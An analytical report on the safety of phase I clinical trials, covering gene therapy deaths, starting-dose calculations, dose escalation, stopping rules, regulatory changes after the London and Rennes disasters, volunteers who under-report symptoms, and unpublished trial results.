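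Careful dose escalation therefore does not by itself make trials as safe as those in healthy volunteers. Much of the difference must come from the drugs or the participants. The comparison cannot show how much each contributes, or whether the cancer trials would have been far deadlier without escalation.

Participants in such trials generally have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments, so a side effect that a healthy adult would recover from can kill them. Doctors may also find it hard to tell whether the drug or the disease caused a death, although the review counted only deaths that the trial reports clearly attributed to treatment.

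Cancer researchers also accept more harm. In the traditional design that Karakunnel and colleagues describe, three patients take a dose. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect serious enough to stop further increases, the next group takes a higher dose. If one does, up to three more patients take the same dose. Researchers stop raising the dose once two patients have had such a reaction. The procedure is meant to find the highest dose patients can tolerate, so some of them are bound to be harmed. Tumours shrank or disappeared in about one in ten of the children, and the chance of such a benefit can justify a risk of death that would be indefensible in healthy people.

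In the review, children with solid tumours had an average of 0.79 severe or life-threatening events on newer targeted drugs, compared with 2.01 on conventional chemotherapy. Yet the death rate was no lower on the targeted drugs, at 1.70% against 1.09%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If drug toxicity explained all the deaths, fewer children should have died on the targeted drugs. There were too few deaths to be sure, but the result suggests that the children's illness contributed a good deal to the deaths.

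The British regulator's figures on first-in-human trials show the same pattern as the main comparison. Sponsors reported suspected serious reactions in 13% of the trials in patients and 2% of those in healthy volunteers. Most of the affected patient trials were in cancer, so these figures cannot separate the effects of illness from those of toxic drugs either. Giving the same drug to healthy people and to patients would provide the best evidence. Researchers do this with some targeted cancer drugs, but the healthy volunteers take only a dose or two, while patients may take the drug for months.

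### Deaths in gene and cell therapy trials

Several children have died after experimental gene treatments since the start of 2025. The reports cannot be used to calculate a death rate, because they leave out patients who were not harmed. They are more useful for showing how animal tests and stepwise dose increases can fail. The table also includes one death in a later-phase trial.

| Treatment | Condition | Trial phase | Who died and how |
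|---|---|---|---|
| CAP-002, gene therapy | STXBP1 disorder, which causes seizures and developmental delay | Phase I/II | A girl under four, of brain swelling |
| HG302, gene editing | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Investigator-initiated, phase not reported | A boy in the high-dose group, of acute lung failure |
| Base editing of the CHD3 gene | Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a developmental disorder | Experimental treatment, phase not reported | A girl of six, of an immune reaction |
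| RP-A501, gene therapy | Danon disease, which causes heart failure | Phase II | One patient, of an infection |

The clearest case is CAP-002, a gene therapy. Its maker, Capsida, altered the shell of the virus used in the treatment so that it would cross from the blood into the brain. Before the trial, Baylor College of Medicine, where the lead investigator worked, reported that monkeys had tolerated the treatment well, with no harmful changes in their tissues. SCGE's *A Clinical Trial of CAP-002 Gene Therapy in Pediatric Patients* (2025) records a plan to treat about 12 children at two dose levels. The first child died about 65 hours after her infusion, and Capsida treated no other children.

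Huxiu's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026) summarises the report on her death published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2026. She had received about half the highest dose given to the monkeys. The virus had collected in the lining of her blood vessels, especially in the brain and lungs, and the vessels had leaked. Researchers then repeated the monkey study with a higher dose, different protective medicines and a brain examination after three days instead of several months. This time they found brain swelling, and one monkey died. Because they had changed several conditions at once, nobody can say which one had kept the first study from finding the danger.

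The small first step limited the harm to one child but could not protect her, because there was no earlier human dose to learn from. In the HG302 trial, three boys had received the treatment without a comparable reaction before the fourth died at the high dose. As in Rennes, the lower doses had given no adequate warning.

Before the girl with the CHD3 mutation died, animal studies had found liver and kidney damage that experts said should have led to further investigation (Palmgren, 2026, *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*). Her disorder was not fatal, and Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026) questions whether researchers should first try such risky treatments on people whose conditions will not kill them. Doctors have long debated how to weigh safety against urgency when a child has an incurable and worsening disease (Cara, 2026, *After 2 Deaths and Reports of Brain Tumors*). Such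 decisions affect the death rate independently of how toxic a treatment is or how carefully researchers raise the dose.

Lists of recent deaths often mix different kinds of evidence. Clinical Trials Arena mentions a death in a Danon disease trial alongside three among patients treated with Elevidys, which the FDA had approved in 2023. CIRM, a Californian public agency that helped pay for the Danon trial, describes it as phase II. None of these four deaths belongs in a count of phase I deaths.

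Two participants also died in a trial of a cell therapy for autoimmune diseases (Wu, 2026, *Artiva to quit autoimmune cell therapy work, cut staff after patient deaths*). The company considers both deaths unrelated to the cells. An investigator linked one to fludarabine, the chemotherapy that prepares patients for the cells. This chemotherapy was part of the treatment, so the distinction matters little for the patient.

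### Differences between classes of drug

If the choice of compounds affects safety, some kinds of drug should cause more adverse events than others, even in healthy volunteers. Emanuel's analysis of Pfizer's trials found a high rate of adverse events for neuropsychiatric drugs. This is unsurprising, because a drug that acts on a healthy brain can easily cause drowsiness, dizziness or a change of mood. A high rate of such complaints does not necessarily mean a high risk of lasting harm.

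There are still reasons to be more careful with drugs that act on the brain. Psychiatric problems made up 5.4% of the adverse events that Liu and Fan recorded for small-molecule drugs in people, but less than 1% of those in animals. Animals cannot report symptoms such as hallucinations, so animal tests are poor at detecting this kind of harm. Of the five best-known deaths in healthy-volunteer drug trials, three were in trials of drugs that act on the nervous system: duloxetine, BIA 10-2474 and E2082. Two of the three were suicides with disputed causes, and five deaths are too few to establish a pattern. Even so, volunteers have better reason to avoid brain drugs than to judge a trial's risk by the number of milligrams in the dose.

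Drugs for common long-term conditions can be very mild. In one phase I study that Karakunnel and colleagues describe, 42 healthy people took 100 mg of the diabetes drug ertugliflozin, about seven times the highest dose in the later patient trials they cite. Most of the side effects were mild, and the volunteers' heart traces showed no important changes. With a compound like this, researchers could probably raise the dose quite carelessly without hurting anyone.

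The risk of biological drugs is more disputed. The Leeds trials showed no significant excess of adverse events with them, while the British industry's guidelines recommend extra caution. The London disaster gives the cautious view some support, because it involved a biological drug at a time when these made up only about 7% of British healthy-volunteer trials. But if biological and chemical drugs were equally dangerous, a single disaster would still involve a biological drug about 7% of the time, and the Rennes disaster ten years later involved a chemical drug.

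Biological drugs also differ greatly from one another. Alirocumab and evolocumab are antibodies, like TGN1412, but they lower cholesterol by blocking a single blood protein, PCSK9, whereas TGN1412 activates most of the body's T cells. In three phase I trials of alirocumab with 133 healthy volunteers, two people had serious adverse events. One was on placebo, and the other had a blocked bowel, which can occur years after an appendix removal, as this volunteer had had. Two phase I trials of evolocumab had no serious adverse events. What a drug is meant to do is therefore a better guide to its risk than whether it is biological.

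## What dose escalation adds to safety

Dose escalation can protect volunteers if a drug's harms grow with the dose, start out mild and appear before the next increase. Drugs that widen the blood vessels usually meet these conditions. Volunteers flush or feel dizzy at one dose, so researchers can stop before anyone collapses at a higher one. TGN1412, however, was already dangerous at its first dose. BIA 10-2474 caused no serious events at four lower repeated doses, then caused brain injuries at the fifth.

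### From a rat's dose to a person's

The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) sets out the usual way to choose a first dose, which starts from the NOAEL, the highest dose with no observed harm in animals. For example, the NOAEL might be 50 mg per kilogram of body weight in rats.

Researchers first convert this to an equivalent human dose. Early work on cancer drugs found that the doses different species can tolerate correlate well per square metre of body surface, and small animals have more surface for their weight. The ratio of weight to surface is about 6 kg per square metre in rats and 37 in people, so researchers divide the rat dose by 37/6, or about 6.2. They then apply a safety factor, normally ten:

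- Human equivalent dose: 50 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 8 mg/kg
- Maximum starting dose: 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 mg/kg
- For a 60 kg adult: 0.8 × 60 = 48 mg

A trial of anle138b, a compound that had shown promise in a mouse model of Parkinson's disease, used this calculation with the same rat NOAEL. Monkeys had tolerated 125 mg/kg, equivalent to about 40 mg/kg in people, but the researchers used the rat result because it gave a lower dose. They calculated a safe starting dose of about 50 mg, according to *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b*.

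The safety factor allows for the chance that people are more sensitive than animals, and for harms, such as headaches, that animals cannot report. The FDA describes a factor of ten as historically accepted, so it is a convention rather than a measured margin. The conversion from animal to human doses is also approximate. Another formula fits the cancer data better and would raise the human equivalent of a rat dose by about 60%, but the agency kept the surface-area method because it gives a lower starting dose.

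TGN1412 shows how little the calculation can protect people when animal results poorly predict human responses. The FDA makes an exception for large proteins injected into the blood, including antibodies such as TGN1412, and researchers scale their doses by weight alone. The monkeys' NOAEL of 50 mg/kg would therefore have become 50 mg/kg in people and 5 mg/kg after the safety factor, which is 50 times the dose that put six men in intensive care.

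The FDA advises a larger safety factor when a drug has a new kind of target or when animal tests are of limited use. It also advises comparing the calculated starting dose with the lowest dose that has the intended effect in animals, particularly for antibodies. Either step could have produced a much lower starting dose for TeGenero's drug, but the company had less reason to take them because it believed that monkeys were a good model for the drug.

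### Starting from the smallest expected effect

With the MABEL method, researchers try to start below the dose that would first have any effect in people, rather than below the dose that first harms animals, as in the NOAEL method. They expose human cells to the drug and find the concentration at which an effect begins, often defined as 10% of the maximum effect. They then estimate the dose that would produce that concentration in the blood, based on how the body distributes and clears the drug.

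*Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports both calculations for one drug, an antibody that directs T cells to attack other cells. The MABEL method gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the NOAEL method gave 3.2, so the MABEL is not always the lower figure. The researchers chose 3, which is about four millionths of the 0.8 mg/kg in the rat example. ABPI advises sponsors to use the lowest estimate when methods disagree and to add a further margin. *Beyond Body Weight* gave similar advice in 2026, when both methods were still in use.

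For TGN1412, the MABEL was a twentieth of the dose given. Nobody knows how the men would have reacted to that amount, but they would probably have reacted much more mildly, which could have warned the researchers before they raised the dose. Starting at the MABEL is less useful against effects that nobody thought to test for. BIA 10-2474 caused harm at 200 times its first dose, probably by acting on something other than its target, so a lower starting dose would not have prevented the Rennes disaster.

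Starting at a very low dose and doubling it at each step makes trials long and large, so more people take a compound that may never become a medicine. *A Brief Survey of First‐in‐Human Studies* (Wexler and Bertelsen, 2011) found that sponsors often used larger safety factors than regulators recommended and most commonly doubled the dose at each step. In cancer trials, the delay can also mean that more patients receive doses too low to help. *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* (Jessen, Cornwell and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a less cautious method of choosing the starting dose could be safe and save time.

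### How far and how fast to go up

At low doses, increases of three to five times are common, according to ABPI. Even doubling uses up the safety factor quickly. Doubling from 48 mg gives doses of 96, 192, 384 and 768 mg, so the fifth dose would exceed the human equivalent of the rat NOAEL, which is about 480 mg. Buoen, Bjerrum and Thomsen (2005), in *How First‐Time‐in‐Human Studies Are Being Performed*, reviewed 105 trials with 3,323 healthy volunteers and found an average of five dose levels and 32 people per trial. By the last level, volunteers' safety may depend more on what happened to earlier cohorts than on the margin from animal tests.

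The right size for each dose increase depends on how steeply harm rises with dose. In a standard model, the odds of harm are proportional to the dose raised to a power h, a measure of steepness. If a dose harms 5% of people, doubling it harms about 10% when h is 1 but 46% when h is 4. At the lower dose, a cohort with six people on the drug has a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of showing no harm. When h is 4, researchers could therefore see no harm in one cohort, double the dose, and make nearly half the volunteers given the drug in the next cohort ill.

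A limit on the highest dose protects volunteers even if the dose steps are badly chosen. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) requires sponsors to set a maximum exposure, meaning the amount of drug that reaches the body, before the trial begins. For healthy people, this should normally stay within the range expected to produce the drug's intended effect. Sponsors must also consider the dose at which the drug fully blocks or activates its target, since a higher dose would have no further benefit. Such a limit might have prevented the Rennes disaster, because 50 mg was far more than was needed to block the enzyme.

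The guideline also rules out raising the dose in healthy volunteers until they can tolerate no more, as cancer researchers do with patients.

### Sentinels, reviews and stopping rules

The European guideline recommends that in every cohort, sentinels take the dose first, one on the drug and, if the trial has a placebo group, one on placebo. Sponsors may depart from this if they give a scientific reason. Some trials use a larger first group. In a Chinese trial of an antibody against the COVID-19 virus, four of the first five volunteers received the drug and one received placebo, and staff watched them for 24 hours, according to *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and immunogenicity of an anti-SARS-CoV-2 monoclonal antibody HFB30132A*. Four people on the drug are more likely than one to reveal a problem, but a drug like TGN1412 would have injured all four.

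A single sentinel can easily miss a harm that is less certain to occur than the reaction to TGN1412. In *Sentinel Dosing*, a statement for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, Bonate, Rogge and colleagues (2025) point out that a harm affecting 10% of people has only a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in the sentinel. Even giving the drug to six people would reveal it only about half the time. They argue that sponsors should use sentinels only when a drug's risks justify the delay, and that a new form of an approved drug might not need them. They call the European rule inflexible, but this overstates its strictness because the guideline allows justified exceptions.

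They also doubt that sentinels would have helped in Rennes. The first man fell ill after five daily doses. If he had been a sentinel who started two days before the others, each of them would already have taken three doses, or 150 mg in total. That might have spared them some of the damage, but only if the sentinel was the first man affected. To give a full warning, a sentinel in a repeated-dose trial would have to finish most of the course before the others started.

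Before each dose increase, the European Medicines Agency expects the review committee to look again at all earlier cohorts as well as the latest. This is because a harm may appear a week after a dose, even though the decision to go higher needed only 48 hours of data. Blood measurements can also show that the drug is building up faster than expected. The limit on exposure applies to the volunteer with the highest level, since an average could hide one person who clears the drug slowly.

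The committee's members usually have a stake in the trial because they come from the sponsor and the clinic. *Beyond the IDMC* (Kosov, Kloss and Bradley, 2026), written by employees of a contract research company, contrasts them with the independent boards that oversee large late-stage trials. Insiders know the participants and can decide quickly, but they may be biased when interpreting a warning sign. The article recommends adding one or two outside members.

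Stopping rules are meant to limit the committee's discretion. In healthy volunteers, the European guideline requires dosing to stop after at least either of these:

- one serious adverse event that is at least possibly related to the drug
- severe but non-serious events, also at least possibly related, in two people in the same cohort

If the first rule had applied in Rennes, the first man's admission to hospital should have stopped the sixth dose, unless the investigator had ruled out the drug as a cause. The guideline leaves that decision to human judgement. It also requires sponsors to tell participants about serious reactions before their next planned dose, which did not happen in Rennes.

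### Bayer's results by dose step

Bayer's repeated-dose trials provide the best available evidence on what happens as researchers raise the dose. Jung and colleagues report the share of men who had an adverse event at each dose step, pooled across 12 compounds.

| Group | Men | Any adverse event | Worst event moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 126 | 49.2% | 4.0% |
| Step 1 | 101 | 53.5% | 5.9% |
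| Step 2 | 101 | 64.4% | 2.0% |
| Step 3 | 100 | 65.0% | 9.0% |
| Step 4 | 59 | 74.6% | 1.7% |
| Step 5 | 9 | 33.3% | 0% |

The share of men with any adverse event rose from 53.5% at the first dose step to 74.6% at the fourth. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The low figure at the fifth step is weak evidence because it comes from a single trial with nine men on the drug. Moderate events did not become more common as the dose rose, and no man on a drug had a severe one.

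Successful escalation should produce this pattern, because the doses were high enough to have effects and the effects stayed mild. But mild compounds would produce the same pattern even without careful escalation. The steps also cover different sets of drugs, since only some trials had a fourth step, and a company may plan more steps for a drug it expects people to tolerate well.

Bayer's researchers mostly started near the bottom of the dose range expected to treat patients and finished near the top. The highest daily dose was only 3 to 10 times the lowest, and no single increase was more than 2.5-fold. The men also benefited from earlier single-dose trials, which had shown how people reacted to each compound.

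None of the 12 trials stopped early. In one, the men tolerated the highest dose poorly because the drug widened their blood vessels too much. Escalation probably prevented harm in that trial, since a much higher first dose could have caused dangerously low blood pressure. The other 11 compounds were well tolerated at every dose, so those trials cannot show whether starting at the top dose would have hurt anyone.

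Based on the investigators' judgments, the European stopping rules would not have halted any of these trials. The closest case was the faint at the first dose step, a serious event that the investigators attributed to the man's medical history. If they had considered the drug a possible cause, the 2017 rule would have required them to stop dosing.

None of the 12 trials stopped early, but 12 is too few to show that early stops are rare, because the true share could still be as high as 22%. There is no known survey of how often healthy-volunteer trials meet a stopping rule or drop a planned dose, although either figure would be better evidence about escalation than the overall rate of harm. There is also no known controlled comparison of trials with and without escalation, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one.

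### What British inspectors found

Escalation can work only if the committee sees the harms that have occurred. MHRA's *Dose Escalation* (2018), a blog post by an inspector at the British medicines regulator, describes trials in which the committee did not see them all. Some adverse events, including serious ones, were in the clinic's records but missing from the data that the committee received. Other events had no rating for severity or cause. Some committees lacked important laboratory results, heart traces or the blood-level measurements that the protocol required. In some cases, researchers missed that a stopping criterion had been met and raised the dose.

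The inspector gives several reasons. Clinics used to record results on paper, and a monitor checked them before anyone entered them in a database. Electronic forms let the sponsor see results sooner, but often before anyone has checked them. Trials at several sites are harder to manage because no single investigator knows all the participants. Outside laboratories may not realise that a committee will use their results to decide on the next dose. Kosov and colleagues also note that committees may review data before staff have fully verified them.

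The post gives no counts, so these findings do not show how common the failures are. It describes dose escalation in healthy-volunteer trials as thorough and well documented, and most of its criticism is of multi-site trials in patients. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that clinics routinely ignore stopping rules when they test drugs on healthy people.

The post reports no disaster from these lapses. One explanation is that a low starting dose, small increases and a cautious stopping rule can leave enough room for one mistake, so a cohort that should not have received a higher dose may still come to no harm. Another is that many of the compounds would have been safe however researchers gave them, in which case following the rules would have prevented little harm. It is hard to tell from these lapses which explanation is right, because the inspector does not report what happened to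 the next cohort. The MHRA also warns that illness can mask a drug's toxicity in patients, so some harm may have gone unnoticed.

The second explanation is probably right for most compounds. It is consistent with Bayer's 11 well-tolerated drugs and with the rarity of serious drug-related events across Pfizer's trials. But escalation could still prevent most disasters. If it prevents nine in ten, EMA's rate of one disaster in about 1,550 first-in-human trials would have been about one in 155 without it. More than 99% of trials would still have ended without a disaster, and a set of 12 would have had a 93% chance of having none. A company could therefore abandon escalation for years without seeing a difference, even though its volunteers faced ten times the risk of a disaster.

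Inspecting a site before dosing begins could catch some of these failures. The Danish Medicines Agency considers inspecting every first-in-human trial before the first participant joins, according to its *Inspection of ‘first in human’ clinical trials*, updated in 2025. It may decide not to inspect if it already knows the site or if the drug's risk is very low.

### The rules after London and Rennes

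The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007, in response to the London trial disaster. It recommended dosing one volunteer in each cohort first, then waiting an adequate time before dosing the others. The expert group that investigated the disaster had also recommended the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) as a basis for starting doses. British regulators began seeking outside experts' advice before approving first-in-human trials of higher-risk drugs. They also introduced voluntary accreditation for phase I clinics, which 14 units held by late 2018.

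These measures addressed the first dose of a dangerous drug, but the Rennes disaster happened late in a trial. The 2017 revision, which took effect in February 2018, therefore extended the guideline to repeated doses and to protocols that combine several studies. It added detailed advice on maximum exposure, the review of new data and stopping rules. The European Medicines Agency's web page for the guideline, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*, still listed this revision as current in August 2026.

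More rules do not necessarily make trials safer. In pharmaphorum's *Call goes out for simpler clinical trial regulation in UK*, Charles Vincent of Imperial College London and Ulrike Lorch of the contract research company Richmond Pharmacology describe a professionally run study that deliberately infected volunteers with the COVID-19 virus, in which staff sometimes found the guidance impossible to follow. They want standard modules that investigators can adapt to each trial. Lorch's company would benefit from simpler rules, but the British inspectors' findings support the view that good written procedures do not guarantee good practice.

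### Measuring the effect of the rules

Comparing disaster rates before and after the 2007 guideline gives little evidence that it worked. EMA's count, which begins in 2005, includes one disaster in the roughly two and a half years before the guideline and one in the eight and a half years after it, so the yearly rate fell by about 70%. But even if the risk had never changed, there was about a 40% chance that at least one of the two disasters would fall in the earlier period. The comparison is also biased because the agency wrote the guideline in response to a disaster, so the earlier period was bound to contain one.

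The effect of the 2017 revision is also hard to assess. Bonate and colleagues, writing in November 2024, mention no later disaster on the scale of London or Rennes. EMA's figures imply about 280 first-in-human trials a year in the European Union, and at that rate about 1,900 took place between February 2018 and November 2024. If the revision had made no difference, there would still have been about a 29% chance of no disaster in that many trials.

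Even if the 2017 revision had prevented every disaster, Europe would need about 4,650 trials without one, or more than 16 years, before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. Detecting a halved rate would take around 30,000 trials, or more than a century. Both calculations assume that the earlier rate was exactly 1 in 1,550. It could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 430, which would make the real comparison harder.

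Researchers could more easily study ordinary serious events. If drug-related ones occur about once per 1,000 enrolments, as in Pfizer's trials, a comparison would need about 47,000 enrolments before the rule and 47,000 after it to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the rate. More than 100,000 healthy people join phase I trials each year, so this is feasible. The Leeds trials ran from 2016 to 2021, on both sides of the revision, but their 3,194 participants are far too few.

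A fall in serious events would not prove that the guideline worked. Companies may have developed milder drugs, improved their laboratory tests or changed when they send volunteers to hospital. Comparing Europe with the United States over the same years could help separate these causes, because the FDA has issued no equivalent guidance on sentinels. But Bonate and colleagues report that the FDA and American ethics boards often ask for sentinels anyway, and a company that runs trials on both continents may use the same protocol in each.

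## Harms that go unreported or unpublished

A comparison of serious event rates before and after a new rule is reliable only if the events are recorded. An outsider can count a harm only if the clinic is in touch with the volunteer when the harm appears, the volunteer mentions it or a test detects it, the investigator considers the drug a possible cause, and the sponsor releases the results.

### Symptoms that volunteers keep to themselves

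Clinics can measure a fever or a raised liver enzyme, but they usually learn of a headache, nausea or a strange mood only if the volunteer tells them. Volunteers may have a financial reason not to, since American trials pay $100 to $300 a day, according to *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework*, and a clinic may drop someone who reports a symptom. *Your Review*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about taking part in phase I trials, claims that most people feel no effect from the drug and that those who do probably will not report it.

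Interviews with volunteers give a less cynical picture. In *To report or not to report*, McManus and Fisher (2018) asked 131 American volunteers about their symptoms and why they had or had not told the staff. Volunteers tended to decide case by case, weighing the money against their own health and the quality of the trial's data. Most were willing to give up some pay if they thought staying silent would endanger them or spoil the results. Some may have been less open with staff in the clinic than they claimed in the interview.

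Many of these volunteers did not regard their symptoms as harm. They played them down, suspected they had imagined them, or blamed hospital beds, clinic food or a lack of coffee. One woman had run a fever once or twice but was reassured because the consent form had listed much worse effects. A man who had been in about 26 trials described a drug that made his mind feel split in two. He kept passing health screenings and took this as proof that no trial had hurt him.

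Volunteers explained away other people's injuries too. One man who had seen a fellow volunteer stop breathing suggested that the volunteer had taken illegal drugs, lied at screening or joined too many trials at once. The man never mentioned the study drug. A woman wrongly remembered the London disaster as a trial in which people died because they had come straight from another study. All six men survived, and investigators blamed the antibody.

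A rare exception was a man who lost a lot of weight and passed out at work during a trial of a diabetes drug. He blamed the drug and did not want to join another trial. His household earned more than $100,000 a year, so he could afford to stop. People who live on trial income have more reason to believe that trials are safe, or at least that they will be fine. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* reports an earlier round of interviews with 178 volunteers, in which 118 rated phase I trials as medium risk or higher, but 97 felt personally safe.

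Money can also encourage false reports. Some clinics pay the full fee to anyone they withdraw for safety reasons, and one man with more than two decades of experience suspected others of exaggerating headaches to go home early.

Nobody knows how far these opposing incentives change the number of mild complaints. Volunteers clearly report many of them, since about half of the men on placebo in Bayer's repeated-dose trials had at least one adverse event. Serious events are harder to hide, because staff in a residential clinic will notice a seizure or a collapse. Concealment therefore probably has little effect on their recorded rate.

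Volunteers' failure to report symptoms could do more damage to dose escalation, which relies on mild symptoms as a warning. Suppose a dose makes 30% of people dizzy, and the next dose would make them faint. If six people take the lower dose, there is a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that none of them will feel dizzy and the committee will go up to the next dose without a warning. If half of those who feel dizzy keep quiet, that chance rises to 38% (0.85⁶).

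### Harms blamed on something else

Investigators at Pfizer's clinics attributed 16 of the 34 serious events to neither the drugs nor the study procedures. They may have misjudged some of these, but at most 12 could have been drug injuries, because the other four happened to people on placebo. If the drugs had caused all 12, there would have been 23 drug-related serious events instead of 11, or 2.1 per 1,000 enrolments instead of 1.0. The true figure is probably lower than 2.1, because some of the 16 clearly had another cause.

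Volunteers' own explanations can affect whether an investigator attributes a symptom to the drug. An investigator has no test for the cause of a headache, so when a volunteer insists that he always gets one without coffee, it is easier to conclude that the drug didn't cause it. He may well be right, since nearly all phase I trials ban caffeine.

Some trial reports leave out events that investigators considered unrelated to the drug, so events they misjudged can go unpublished. If a report lists every event, separately for drug and placebo, readers can check whether the drug group fared worse.

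### Injuries that appear after the last visit

A clinic can record only what happens before its last contact with the volunteer, which often comes within four weeks of the final dose. Some toxic effects take longer to appear, as fialuridine's liver damage did. A volunteer who falls ill three months after a trial will probably see his own doctor, who may not know that he took an experimental drug. If screening for another trial finds the problem first, the clinic running that trial will turn him away, and the clinic that gave him the drug may never hear of it.

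Late injuries are even harder to trace in people who volunteer often. The 178 Americans in the first round of interviews reported 1,948 phase I trials. The median was five each, but 46 people had been in 11 or more, and one had been in as many as 200. Even if everyone else had been in the most trials possible for their group, those 46 people would account for 1,264 of the trials (65%), an average of at least 27 each. If one of them developed kidney disease at 50, it would be very difficult to work out which of 27 drugs, if any, had caused it.

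This sample exaggerates how common frequent volunteers are. The researchers recruited people who were in a clinic at the time, and someone who joins six trials a year is more likely to be there than someone who joins one in a lifetime. But frequent volunteers still account for a large share of enrolments, and for the safety record that matters as much as their share of people.

#### What volunteer registers can show

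Britain has a national register, the Over-Volunteering Prevention System (TOPS), to stop people from taking part in phase I trials too often. It is free to every organisation that runs these trials in the country. According to the Health Research Authority, the public body that oversees ethics review of British trials, clinics must enter each participant in the register before recruiting them, as a condition of ethics approval.

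The United States has no central register that prevents people from joining two trials at once. *Using clinical trial diaries to track patterns of participation*, which follows three American volunteers in detail, describes how they qualified at more than one clinic and travelled to find trials. Someone who joins a new trial before the required wait is over may still have the last drug in their body when they take the next. If they then have a reaction, the investigators could blame the wrong drug or miss an interaction between the two.

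Japan's register of trial volunteers can be used to stop people from volunteering too often, but it does not record whether anyone came to harm. Researchers can use such a register to count how often people volunteer, but not to tell whether frequent volunteers become ill more often.

Linking a register to hospital and death records could answer that question, but comparing volunteers with the general population could mislead. Nearly half of the 178 American volunteers had a household income below $25,000, and 41% were unemployed or retired. Poverty damages health, so frequent volunteers might become ill more often than the general population even if the drugs were harmless. Health screening has the opposite effect. Volunteers whose health declines stop qualifying, so those who remain look healthy even if the trials have harmed many others. Studies of factory workers have a similar problem,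 because workers who become ill leave and the job looks safe when only those who remain are studied. A fairer comparison group would be people who passed the same screening at about the same time but never took a study drug, for instance because the trial was already full.

Ethics boards cannot fill this gap because they assess one trial at a time. A board might reasonably approve each of 30 trials without anyone asking whether one person should join all of them.

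### Trials that never reach a journal

Most phase I trials in France in the mid-1990s were not published as journal articles. Decullier, Chan and Chapuis (2009), in *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials*, followed up drug trials that 25 of the country's 48 ethics committees had approved in 1994. In 2001 they sent questionnaires to the investigators and received usable answers for 140 of the 163 phase I trials. Of the 127 that had finished, only 21 (17%) had appeared as a full article in a scientific journal, compared with 43% of completed trials in later phases.

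Investigators gave confidentiality as the main reason for not publishing phase I results. About a third of the unpublished trials had produced some other output, most often an internal report, which is of little use to anyone outside the company.

The true share could be lower than 17%, because investigators who did not reply may have been less likely to publish. It could also be higher, because the researchers may have missed some articles. The files were anonymous, so the researchers could not look the trials up in a database and relied on what the investigators told them. The trials are also more than 30 years old.

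#### Whether the missing trials were more dangerous

In the French study, investigators classed the results of 83 phase I trials by whether they had confirmed the trial's hypothesis. Of the 71 trials that had, 18 were published in a journal, compared with none of the 12 that had not. This may be a clue to unpublished harms, though the study did not compare injuries in published and unpublished trials. An unconfirmed hypothesis could mean that people tolerated the drug worse than expected, but it could equally mean that the body absorbed a tablet more slowly than hoped. With only 12 such trials, the difference could also be due to chance.

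Six of the 133 trials that started did not finish. Decullier and colleagues found that phase I trials stopped early mainly because of adverse effects or the results of an interim analysis, whereas later-phase trials stopped mainly because they could not recruit enough people. The 17% figure covers only completed trials, so it excludes the few in which something was most likely to have gone wrong.

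In cancer research, early-phase trials go unpublished more often when the drug is abandoned than when it is approved. Lucassen, Schutte and colleagues (2026), in *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology*, searched for the results of both kinds of trial. Of 64 trials that supported applications for drugs the European Medicines Agency approved between 2017 and 2020, seven (11%) had no full article or full public report. Of 57 trials of drugs that companies later abandoned, 22 (39%) had neither, and for 11 of those 22 the researchers found no results of any kind.

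Trial results can remain partly unpublished even for an approved drug. The first trial of the cancer drug cemiplimab enrolled about 400 patients and ended in 2019. By January 2026, the trial's sponsor had published partial results covering 196 of them.

Lucassen and colleagues studied trials in cancer patients and excluded any that enrolled only healthy people, so the percentages may not apply to healthy volunteers. The true gap for abandoned drugs may also be wider than 39%, because the researchers found those trials by searching public registers and would have missed any that sponsors never registered.

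If the same pattern holds in healthy volunteers, published articles overrepresent the drugs that did well. That would make the published record look too safe, but perhaps not by much, because the unpublished trials include many of the safest as well as some of the most dangerous. Companies drop about a third of experimental drugs mainly for economic reasons, as Decullier and colleagues point out, and these drugs may be harmless. Many other phase I trials go unpublished because their results are dull, such as bioequivalence studies that find a generic tablet to be the same as the original. These studies are probably safer than the average first-in-human trial.

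For a volunteer, a single hidden result can matter more than a biased average. Decullier and colleagues write that the London injuries might have been avoided if the results of an earlier, unpublished trial of a similar antibody had been known. This is possible, although TeGenero would also have had to recognise that the antibodies were similar enough for the earlier results to serve as a warning.

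### How much worse the unpublished trials would have to be

A short calculation shows how far unpublished trials could change the overall rate of harm. Let s be the share of enrolments that belong to published trials, and suppose that harm is k times as common in unpublished trials as in published ones. The overall rate is then s + (1 − s)k times the published rate. Setting this equal to 2 gives the value of k at which the overall rate is double the published one:

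k = 1 + 1/(1 − s)

If more trials are missing, they can be less dangerous and still double the rate. The table gives the formula's results for a doubling and a tenfold increase at each of the three publication rates.

| Trials | Source | Share unpublished | k needed to double the rate | k needed to raise it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French phase I trials approved in 1994 | Decullier and colleagues | 83% | 2.2 | 12 |
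| Early trials of abandoned cancer drugs | Lucassen and colleagues | 39% | 3.6 | 24 |
| Early trials of approved cancer drugs | Lucassen and colleagues | 11% | 10 | 83 |

If 17,000 of 100,000 enrolments were in published trials with one drug-related serious event per 1,000, those trials would have had 17 such events. For the overall rate to be two per 1,000, the other 83,000 enrolments would need to have had 183 events, or 2.2 per 1,000.

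The calculation treats the share of trials as if it were the share of enrolments. If published trials were on average twice as large as unpublished ones, k in the French case would only have to rise from 2.2 to 2.4.

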